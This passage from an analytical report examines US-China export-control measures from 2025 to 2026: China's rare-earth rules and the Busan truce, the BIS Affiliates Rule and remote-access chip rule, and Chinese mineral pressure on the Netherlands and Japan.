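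Lawyers also disagreed about the case-by-case review for chip and AI uses. Squire Patton Boggs thought it applied to every item under Chinese export control, including gallium and germanium. Jones Day thought it applied only to the rare-earth goods in No. 61. JETRO's lawyers could not say how it would differ from the ordinary review, in which officials also look at each application. A Chinese lawyer writing in Chambers (2026), a legal guide, listed these uses among those MOFCOM would generally not approve, although the announcement provides only for case-by-case review.

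Companies would also have had trouble checking their customers, because MOFCOM has not defined "foreign military users" and, as White & Case noted, China had never published its watch list. The firm was unsure whether the 50% test would spread to China's other export controls.

### How the rules compare with the American ones

Chinese officials could point out that the United States had made such rules first. Cui writes that until 1987 any amount of controlled American content could bring a foreign product under American export rules. Washington then set a threshold of 25%, later lowered it to 10% in certain cases, and in October 2022 set it at zero for some chip-related goods. The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and since 2020 BIS has written special versions of it against Huawei and other Chinese companies.

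| | American rules | Announcement No. 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for controlled content in foreign goods | 25%, 10% or zero, depending on the case | 0.1% |
| Goods under control | More than 3,000 items | 13 rare-earth materials, certain magnets and their parts, and certain targets |
| Foreign goods made with the controlling country's technology | Direct products of certain technology or software, or of plants built with it | Goods on the two lists made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
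| Destinations | Rules vary by country, buyer and use | Every country except China |
| Subsidiaries | Holdings of several listed firms count together towards 50% | 50%, with no mention of adding holdings together |
| Organisations listed by October 2025 | Over 1,100 in mainland China | 82 in total, 74 of them American |

The Chinese threshold of 0.1% is 250 times lower than the American 25%, but the two apply to very different goods. The American rule covers thousands of kinds of controlled goods, some of them expensive. Rare earths are usually a tiny part of a product's cost, so a 25% threshold would have missed the German magnet. China could control products through these materials only by setting the threshold close to zero.

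A China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the announcement an escalation. The specialist said the equivalent American step, which Washington has not taken, would be to require a licence for every sale worldwide of a chip made with American technology. Cui replied that China applied its rules abroad only to rare earths, out of the more than 900 items it had under export control. He also asked whether Americans would really prefer a Chinese system like their own, with easy licences for friendly countries and refusals for hostile ones.

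The Chinese rules covered nearly all the world's trade in the goods they listed, including trade with no connection to the United States or to any army, though Cui is right that they covered far fewer goods and companies than the American rules. A German supplier selling magnets to a French carmaker would have had to apply to Beijing for a licence, which American rules rarely require for such a sale between allies. Mayer Brown similarly objects that the Chinese rules caught a wide range of commercial goods regardless of their security uses.

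### Could China have enforced it?

The foreign-made clauses never took effect. MOFCOM suspended all six announcements on 7 November as part of the truce that Trump and Xi had agreed in Busan. Nos. 55 to 58 were due to start the next day, and the content and technology rules more than three weeks later. Only No. 62 and the origin rule had taken effect, and they were in force for about four weeks.

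Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute thought China could not yet enforce the rules because it was almost impossible to track all the shipments. In the Washington Examiner's *China may not be able to follow through rare earths trade war*, he called the threat a bluff, but said it would become real because companies that applied for licences would be giving China the information it needed. Hendrix described a harsher penalty in the same article, saying that a company that exported without a licence could put its whole country's access to the materials at risk.

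The antimony trade through Thailand and Mexico supports the argument in Scissors. Chinese officials had trouble stopping companies in China from smuggling, and tracing a few grams of dysprosium through a magnet, a motor and a pump in three other countries would have been much harder. An inspector can detect dysprosium in a magnet but would struggle to tell which country it came from. Chinese law provides for fines of five to ten times the value of an illegal deal, according to Chambers, but a company with no business in China could ignore them.

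Large manufacturers could not have ignored the rules so easily, because most of them would have to apply again for licences to buy Chinese magnets. MOFCOM could have delayed or refused the next licence without proving a violation in court. South Korean media reported that China had already written to Korean manufacturers in April, telling them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to American military contractors.

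The ministry's workload might have been the bigger obstacle. In May and June it had struggled to process licences for magnets leaving China. The content rule would also have required licences for each later sale of those magnets, and of many parts containing them, from one foreign country to another. Most likely, big, visible companies would have complied and waited for licences, small traders would have carried on as before, and officials would have checked the shipments they cared about most, such as those to weapons makers. The rule would have put effective pressure on particular companies but done little to control the world's magnets.

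### The American reply

On 10 October Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, to start on 1 November "or sooner", and American export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. The tariff would have been added to duties that already included 10% under the reciprocal tariffs and 20% over the fentanyl trade, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S.-China Trade War Heating Up Again*. The 130% in the headline of *Trump to hike China tariffs to 130% and impose software export controls* (Ma, 2025) is the sum of these three tariffs and leaves out older tariffs on particular goods. Trump also suggested that he might cancel his meeting with Xi.

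MOFCOM responded on 11 October by complaining that in the 20 days since the Madrid talks the United States had put more Chinese organisations on its blacklists, issued the Affiliates Rule and gone ahead with port fees on Chinese ships. American officials said the Chinese announcements had come "out of the blue", while Chinese officials said they had given notice through the two countries' export-control dialogue. Cui thought both accounts could be true if the American agencies had not told each other about the notice.

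Neither the tariff nor the software limits took effect, because the two presidents reached their truce two days before the deadline. Bessent had been confident throughout that the meeting would go ahead. He said the United States had a dozen countermeasures ready, and mentioned Chinese students in the United States, as well as jet engines and raw materials for plastics, both of which Washington had already withheld in the spring.

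### Overreach or a successful move?

Some Americans saw the October rules as a mistake by China. The rules applied to every country, so Bessent could describe them as an attack on the whole world and call on allies to oppose them together. They also gave investors a reason to back other suppliers. By the following Monday, shares in the American mining company MP Materials had risen more than 21% and those in USA Rare Earth more than 26%. A rise over a few days is weak evidence that new refineries will be built, but it suggests that investors expected governments and manufacturers to pay more for supplies from outside China.

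The other reading is that China got what it wanted. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, six weeks after introducing it, and Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. The terms look favourable to China, because the US rule was already restricting companies while most of the Chinese rules had not taken effect. China also kept the April licensing requirements, which had caused the magnet shortage.

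An American official quoted in the Financial Times said that China had used the Affiliates Rule as an excuse, because nobody could write such complex rules in two weeks. Cui agreed that the preparation had taken much longer. Party leaders had called in 2019 for laws that China could apply abroad, and the legal basis was ready by December 2024. But this preparation does not show that China would have used the rules without provocation. BIS had also drafted its rule months before issuing it. The 50% clause and the timing suggest that MOFCOM had most of the package ready and issued it when it did because of the Affiliates Rule.

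Ren Yi, a well-known Chinese commentator, thought the aim was to teach Washington a lesson. He compared Washington to a child who touches something hot and is careful afterwards. In his view, American officials planning a new restriction in the middle of talks would remember what had happened last time.

There is some evidence that the October 2025 rules led the United States to restrain its own export controls. BIS has extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS also added a record 257 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in 2024, according to a Reuters count in Inside Retail's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026), but has added them more slowly since Trump returned to office. He returned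 nine months before the October package, however, so other causes, including his wish for a trade deal, must explain part of the slowdown.

The view that the rules were a successful move fits events up to the truce better than the view that they were an overreach, because China won the suspension of the rule it had objected to and the threatened tariff never came. Any harm to China from overreach would take longer to appear. The lawyer in Chambers advises companies to use the pause to trace the Chinese rare earths in their products, so that they can comply if the rules return. That work also shows a manufacturer which parts it would have to buy elsewhere to escape the rules.

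## The truce from November 2025 to January 2027

In Busan on 30 October 2025, Trump agreed to pause the recent Affiliates Rule in exchange for Xi pausing China's six announcements of 9 October. The year-long truce also paused various tariffs and port fees, and officials from both countries have since extended it into January 2027. The two governments never publicly agreed on what would happen to China's older mineral controls.

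### The terms agreed in Busan

The White House published the fullest list of terms in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States agreed to cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points and to keep its higher reciprocal tariffs on hold, leaving the reciprocal rate at 10%. It also suspended the Affiliates Rule and measures against Chinese shipping for one year from 10 November 2025.

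China agreed to suspend the October rules for all countries, along with the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March. It also agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. It promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The American commitments include nothing on the sale of advanced chips or chipmaking tools. The closest item concerns the Affiliates Rule, which determines which Chinese companies the blacklist covers.

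The White House claimed that China would do much more on minerals than pause the October rules. It announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for the benefit of American users and their suppliers around the world, and called this the "de facto removal" of the older controls too. Versions of the text differ on when those controls began. One has "since 2023", the year the licences began. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* quotes another that gives April 2025 and October 2022. That version was probably a mistake, because October 2022 was the month of the American chip restrictions.

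China's own notices committed it to less than the White House claimed. In *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the customs administration suspended the six October announcements until 10 November 2026. Two days later, in *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), MOFCOM suspended the clause of Notice No. 46 on sales to American buyers until 27 November 2026. Each notice is one sentence long, and neither mentions general licences. When the law firm Pillsbury listed what China had put into effect, it included these two suspensions alongside the White House's broader claim.

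Since MOFCOM has granted general licences only to selected exporters, it could slow exports again without violating anything it has published. The Geneva agreement of May 2025 left the same gap, which led to a quarrel within weeks.

### What is paused, and until when

The pauses were due to end in November 2026. Officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and agreed to extend the arrangements until 10 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026).

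MOFCOM then extended its pauses on different days and to different dates. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it published a notice, dated 23 November, extending the pause on the ban on sales to American buyers to 27 January.

Washington also extended its side of the truce, with BIS keeping the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

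| Measure | Country | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six announcements of October 2025, including the rules for foreign-made goods | China | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | China | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations listed in April 2025 | China | Paused for two months from 10 November 2026 |
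| Extra 24% tariff on American goods | China | Paused for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping | United States | Paused until 9 January 2027 |
| Licences for gallium, germanium and graphite (2023) and antimony (2024) | China | In force, never paused |
| Licences for seven rare earths and certain magnets (April 2025) | China | In force, never paused |
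| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | In force, never paused |
| Restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools (since 2022) | United States | In force, with later changes |

While the sales ban is paused, a Chinese company that wants to sell gallium to an American chipmaker must still apply for a licence, but officials no longer presume they will refuse it, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) explained. Exporters to the 16 American organisations must also apply, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Glaser pointed out in World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, that the November extension does not cover heavy rare earths.

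The text of the Affiliates Rule also remains in the American regulations. BIS can bring the rule back without further notice, so Crowell & Moring advises exporters to prepare for its return.

### A year of talks and complaints

Trump and Xi met three times between January and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Washington meeting in September, they proposed a plan for mutual tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods. The cuts would cover types of American farm products that made up about $17 billion of China's imports in 2024. The two sides had not completed the plan by November, according to the Anadolu news agency, cited by UA.News in *中国延长暂停对美国进口商品加征24%关税两个月* (2026).

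At Busan, the White House had promised to lower tariffs, but American courts then ruled that Trump could not impose those tariffs under his emergency powers. His administration planned to replace them under Section 301, an older trade law, and China's tariff commission said on 9 November that it would adjust its own tariffs if that happened. The rulings left Washington with less to offer, and the Affiliates Rule became a larger part of its offer.

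American officials complained throughout the year that China was not delivering the minerals. On 6 November Bessent told He Lifeng, China's lead negotiator, that it was important for China to carry out its Busan commitments fully and immediately. Greer named farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to *中国继续暂停实施24%对美加征关税税率 为期两个月* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He Lifeng in turn expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions.

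The size of China's shortfall depends on the measure. United Daily News cites a think-tank analysis that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan. In the first half of 2026, magnet shipments were only about a fifth below their earlier average. The larger figure may refer to metals and compounds, of which yttrium has been especially scarce, but the newspaper does not identify the think tank or describe its method. Both figures are hard to reconcile with a "de facto removal" of controls.

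### American decisions on chips during the truce

Trump substantially relaxed the chip restrictions a few weeks after Busan. On 8 December 2025 he announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the American government. By BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the chip the two governments had argued over in July. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips remained off limits.

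The announcement did not mention minerals, and there were other reasons for it. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to China, and the government stood to collect a share of the proceeds. Trump's desire for good relations with Xi probably contributed, and that desire may have come partly from fear of another magnet shortage. But nobody has shown a direct exchange like the one involving chip-design software in June 2025.

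Most of the later American decisions on record tightened restrictions on China. In June 2026 MOFCOM protested a Commerce Department move to close what the department regarded as loopholes in its chip rules, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies and imposed sanctions on Chinese firms over the alleged theft of trade secrets. MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures" in reply and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

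### The November rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. The company sends its data and programs over the internet, and the chip never enters China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its limits on direct sales to China.

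BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 15 November 2026, days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or with a parent company there, more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

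The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to the news site TechCrunch. Developers use tens of thousands of chips or more to train a leading AI model.

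Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H200 chips at one site and 400 at another. The sites reach about 8 million and 6.3 million, so neither exceeds the limit by itself. But if the operator has networked them to share work, BIS counts them together, and the total of 14.2 million requires a licence.

The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains how BIS tried to close the obvious ways round the limit:

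- **Middlemen:** A data centre also needs a licence if it serves a company from elsewhere that is training an AI model for a Chinese one.
- **Later changes of use:** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese firms.
- **Foreign-made servers:** Putting an American chip into a foreign server does not remove the control, because BIS has switched off the usual de minimis thresholds where someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.
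- **Missing paperwork:** If a data centre cannot or will not show who owns its customers, the chip seller must generally assume the worst.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS exempted computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users.

BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls when deciding on licence applications.

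Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips sent there or lower their standing in the American export-control system. It had not penalised any country in these ways by the time the rule took effect. Malaysia had meanwhile decided to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

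Lawyers doubt some of BIS's reasoning. The agency maintains that its October 2023 rule, which barred exports "for an entity" based in China, already covered rented chips. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deals "contestable".

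The rule's severity will depend on how many licences BIS grants. Officials will review the data-centre applications case by case, without a stated presumption of refusal, so they could allow much of the present trade to continue or stop nearly all of it. Foreign companies have faced the same uncertainty with MOFCOM's mineral licences since 2023.

### China's threat and the extension a week later

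On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The charge of long-arm jurisdiction applies equally to China's Announcement No. 61.

A MOFCOM spokesperson made a more specific threat the same day, telling reporters that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Such language has sometimes preceded action, as it did before the October 2025 package.

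This time China kept minerals out of the dispute. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to come back into force on 27 November, ten days after the threat, but MOFCOM extended the pause. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, told Global Times (2026) that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen between the threat and the extension, and the meeting may have persuaded China to wait. China also had more to gain from waiting than it had in October 2025. BIS had not yet decided on any data-centre licences, and a two-month extension let MOFCOM reconsider in late January, three weeks before the American deadline for existing data centres. Restoring the ban at once would have given up the threat as leverage before Chinese officials knew how strictly BIS meant to apply its rule. It would also have risked the return of the Affiliates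 Rule.

Tariffs soon strained the truce as well. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over what it considers excess manufacturing capacity, part of a set of new tariffs on major trading partners. He Yadong, a MOFCOM spokesman, said the next day that China reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America (2026).

### Did minerals buy restraint on chips?

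The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that China's controls won a US concession. The law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes BIS as suspending the rule "in return for" the delay of China's October controls, and Crowell & Moring describe the extended truce in the same way. The two governments also extended both pauses to the same date in 2026, and it is hard to explain otherwise why BIS would shelve the rule so soon after issuing it.

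The long delay before the remote-access rule also fits the claim. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences, and promised a replacement. For the next 18 months Chinese firms could rent advanced chips abroad while Washington and Beijing negotiated over magnets. But BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule largely because chip companies and allied governments objected to it, and its apparent doubts about its legal powers could also explain the wait. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, nevertheless credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

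The H200 decision is weaker support, for the reasons given above. If fear of a mineral cut-off had been the main motive, American officials would probably also have eased the limits on chipmaking tools, which China wants at least as much as the H200. The truce did not ease those limits.

The November rule is strong evidence against a broad version of the claim. It closes a route to advanced chips that Chinese AI companies relied on. Washington issued it during the truce, while China still controlled the supply of heavy rare earths and could restore its ban on three other minerals by letting the suspension expire. American officials evidently thought that China would not retaliate severely, or that the rule was worth the risk.

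BIS's press statement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government. Politico reported that Bessent pushed the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Bessent was also the cabinet member who negotiated the truce, so he knew as well as anyone in Washington what China might do to the mineral supply.

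Domestic politics may have outweighed that danger for a time. Members of Congress had been accusing the Commerce Department of letting chips reach China. Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the restrictions, had just resigned as head of Nvidia and did not return until 23 November, when Trump helped to have him reinstated. If the industry's influence was unusually low that week, the rule is weaker evidence of how Washington judged the mineral threat. Officials may still soften the rule through the licences they grant.

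The evidence suggests that, by threatening the supply of minerals, China got the United States to suspend one rule for as long as China keeps its own October rules suspended. The threat may also have delayed other restrictions. China did not obtain a general American commitment to stop restricting chips, and the United States added a major restriction a year into the truce. China still requires the export licences that caused the shortage of 2025, so the United States has not secured its access to minerals either.

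### The deadlines after Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. MOFCOM has said it is confident that the two sides can work out a further extension before the end of the year. If they fail, China's October rules and the American Affiliates Rule can both return after 10 January. The ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States can return after 27 January.

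## Pressure on American partners: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

If the Netherlands or Japan dropped out of the chip restrictions, Chinese factories could buy chipmaking tools there that American companies are barred from selling them. China has cut mineral supplies to both countries since 2023, and Korean media reported that it warned South Korean companies against supplying the American military. Chinese customs data confirm the cuts, but reports of the warnings rely mainly on unnamed sources. Only the Dutch cut coincided with a dispute over chips. China cut supplies to Japan over Taiwan, and reportedly warned the South Korean companies in response to American tariffs.

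### The Netherlands

Until August 2023 the Netherlands bought most of the raw gallium that China exported, as well as small amounts of germanium. Wachtmeister found that Chinese sales of both metals to the Netherlands stopped when export licensing began on 1 August and had not resumed by October 2025. China never published a ban on sales to the Netherlands.

The Dutch government announced its limits on chipmaking tools days before MOFCOM announced the licences, and the limits took effect on 1 September 2023, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) by OSW, a Polish think tank. China therefore stopped the shipments a month before the Dutch rules applied, when the Dutch government could still have softened them.

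The table shows what happened to Chinese exports to three American partners after each control began. It follows Wachtmeister's account of the customs data, which ends in October 2025.

| Chinese export | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought | Stopped | Some shipments, almost none in 2025 | Some shipments, almost none in 2025 |
| Gallium, wrought | Stopped | Resumed | Not given |
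| Germanium, wrought | Stopped | Resumed at a much lower level | Not given |
| Natural flake graphite | Resumed at a lower level | Continued as before | Continued as before |
| Antimony, unwrought | Stopped | Some shipments | Some shipments |
| Dysprosium oxide | Stopped | Far below the earlier level | Almost all of China's exports |

Japan joined the chip restrictions in the same month as the Netherlands but fared much better, as it could still buy wrought gallium, germanium and graphite from China. This difference is odd if China was punishing countries for joining.

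Resale may explain the difference. Rotterdam is a major trading port, and much of the gallium shipped to the Netherlands probably went to traders rather than Dutch factories. Licence applications must name an end user, which a trader buying for stock cannot do. American customs recorded imports of 1.1 tonnes of Chinese gallium and 4.5 tonnes of Chinese germanium between August 2023 and October 2024, and Fastmarkets suggested that this metal could have come from stocks Europeans bought before China required licences. If Chinese officials wanted to keep the metals from American buyers, they had good reason to stop traders from refilling those stocks.

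This explanation has a weakness, because any Dutch manufacturer that needed gallium could have named itself as the end user, yet no shipments were recorded for more than two years. Antimony exports do not help settle the question, because China stopped selling antimony to nearly all of Europe. China's main purpose was probably to prevent resale to Americans, and its officials may have seen the effect on the Dutch as an advantage.

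The cut-off did not change the Netherlands' policy. The Dutch export limits took effect on schedule, and in September 2024 the government extended them to two more ASML machines, the Twinscan NXT:1970i and 1980i. MOFCOM said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*.

The Dutch government has since resisted American pressure to go further. The MATCH Act, a bill that American senators introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before ASML's most advanced ones. Otherwise, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The Dutch foreign ministry called this reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s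 *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December and plans to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Dutch have strong reasons to oppose the bill even without a threat to their mineral supplies. ASML earned about a third of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion in China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing machines there could cut revenue by 14–15%. The EU's trade commissioner and the French government have also objected to the bill. Fear of retaliation may add to the opposition. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that the country would be vulnerable to Chinese countermeasures if it agreed to the American controls.

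China has meanwhile tried persuasion. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) followed talks in Beijing on 25 November between the two foreign ministers, Tom Berendsen and Wang Yi. The declaration reaffirmed the importance of consultations on export controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Berendsen told reporters during the visit that his government was working to stop the MATCH Act, but the Netherlands has not announced plans to withdraw any of its existing limits.

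The Netherlands gave way faster when China held back finished chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and China responded by restricting exports of components that Nexperia finishes at its Chinese plants. European carmakers depend heavily on these parts, and in November China granted exemptions and the Dutch government stepped back, according to the German broadcaster DW.

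### A German company in ASML's supply chain

On 24 July 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to 14 organisations in the European Union, including Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, and Sindlhauser Materials, a German coatings company in ASML's supply chain. The ministry also barred companies and individuals abroad from passing Chinese-made dual-use items on to the 14 organisations.

The dispute was about Russia. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson called the ban a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* gives the companies' alleged dealings with Taiwan as the official reason, but the ministry's explanation is better evidence.

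Sindlhauser bought almost all its rare earths and other critical minerals from China, and by October it was at risk of going out of business within months. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for other suppliers and recycle material it already had. Officials told Bloomberg they believed China had spent a year and a half collecting information on Western supply chains and had used it to find Sindlhauser. China could easily have collected this information from mineral licence applications, but nobody has shown that it did.

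EU and Chinese officials then discussed an exchange in which the EU would remove one Chinese company from its sanctions list and China would then lift its restrictions on Sindlhauser. Every EU member state had to approve the removal. On 26 November the EU took the Yusha Group, a textile company from Hubei province, off the list. According to United Daily News, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP had named Yusha in October as the company under discussion. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) reported that MOFCOM welcomed the decision and said it was assessing requests from EU companies to come off China's own list, but it did not say which companies had applied.

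If reports of an exchange are right, China got 27 governments to lift a sanction by banning mineral exports to one small company. The concession was small and left the chip restrictions unchanged. However, China could make a similar threat over chipmaking tools, because ASML also depends on other specialised suppliers.

### Japan: the warning of 2024

Japan restricts exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, according to Reuters' *China warns Japan of retaliation over potential new chip curbs*. In April 2024, Japan announced plans to expand its controls. That September, Bloomberg reported that China had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further limited the sale and servicing of such equipment (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024, *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*).

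Their sources were unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said senior Chinese officials had repeated the threat in several meetings. The sources did not say the officials had mentioned minerals. According to The Japan Times's version of the story (2024), the concern about minerals came from Toyota, which privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals carmakers need. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, instead reported that Chinese officials had warned Toyota. China's foreign ministry responded only in general terms, saying it opposed the "artificial disruption" of supply chains, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

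There are therefore credible reports that China made a general threat of retaliation, but not that it threatened to cut mineral exports. It did not cut them at the time either. China was still selling gallium to Japan in early 2025, and its rare-earth exports to Japan reached their highest monthly level of the year in November 2025.

Japan kept its existing limits on chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act is aimed at Japan as well as the Netherlands, which suggests that Japan has not gone as far as the United States wanted. China's threat may have discouraged it, but Japanese toolmakers also had sales in China to protect, so the gap between Japanese and American rules is weak evidence that the threat worked.

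### Japan: the restrictions of 2026

China restricted mineral exports to Japan in 2026 in a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be an existential threat to Japan, which under Japanese law could justify a military response. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen Japan's military. A spokesperson called the ban a direct response to Takaichi's remarks (Gong 2026, *Beijing bans dual-use exports to Japan over meddling in China's Taiwan*). The ban took effect at once and also made companies in other countries liable if they broke it.

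The last category in the ban is broad enough for MOFCOM to refuse sales to civilian manufacturers. In February it banned dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese organisations and put 20 more on its watch list, and in June it did the same to another 40, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The ban now covers subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric.

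Chinese exports to Japan changed unevenly. Jennings and Nurmamat, in *China cuts exports of 2 hi-tech metals to Japan*, found no shipments of gallium or germanium in January and February, while magnet shipments rose. By July the picture was different, according to an analysis of customs data by the Kyodo news agency in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*:

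- China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium since January, and no unalloyed yttrium or scandium.
- It had also stopped exporting molybdenum powder, which goes into missile parts, and some tungsten products.
- Magnet exports fell by 35% between April and May.
- Gallium exports resumed in May, and exports of germanium and graphite showed no significant change.

The two accounts of germanium differ, probably because the quantities are small. Japan had bought only 400 kg in the first two months of 2025, so one or two later shipments could have made up the loss. The dysprosium cut is also smaller than it looks, because China had sold Japan very little dysprosium oxide since introducing rare-earth licences in April 2025. The Taiwan dispute ended the remaining trade but did not cause most of the decline.

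Takahide Kiuchi of the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a three-month curb on rare earths like the one China imposed in 2010 would cost Japanese businesses 660 billion yen (about $4.2 billion), and that a year-long curb would reduce Japan's GDP by 0.43%, according to Asia Financial's *Japan Says China's Dual-Use Export Ban is 'Unacceptable'*. The actual restrictions have been narrower than the curbs in these estimates, and Japan has continued to receive magnets.

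Japan protested and demanded that China withdraw the January ban. A Japanese government source told Reuters that China had previously avoided seriously hurting Japanese business and might now be trying to stir up criticism of Takaichi in Japan (*China Bans Dual-Use Goods Exports for Japan Military over Taiwan Remarks*, 2026). Takaichi had not retracted the remark when the ban began, and she appears not to have done so since.

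In October the Financial Times reported that Japan, fearing a shortage of yttrium, had asked Washington to press China to ease the rare-earth controls. China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The ministry did not mention chips. China's pressure has not changed Japan's position on Taiwan, but it has given the United States another mineral problem to raise with China during the truce.

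### South Korea

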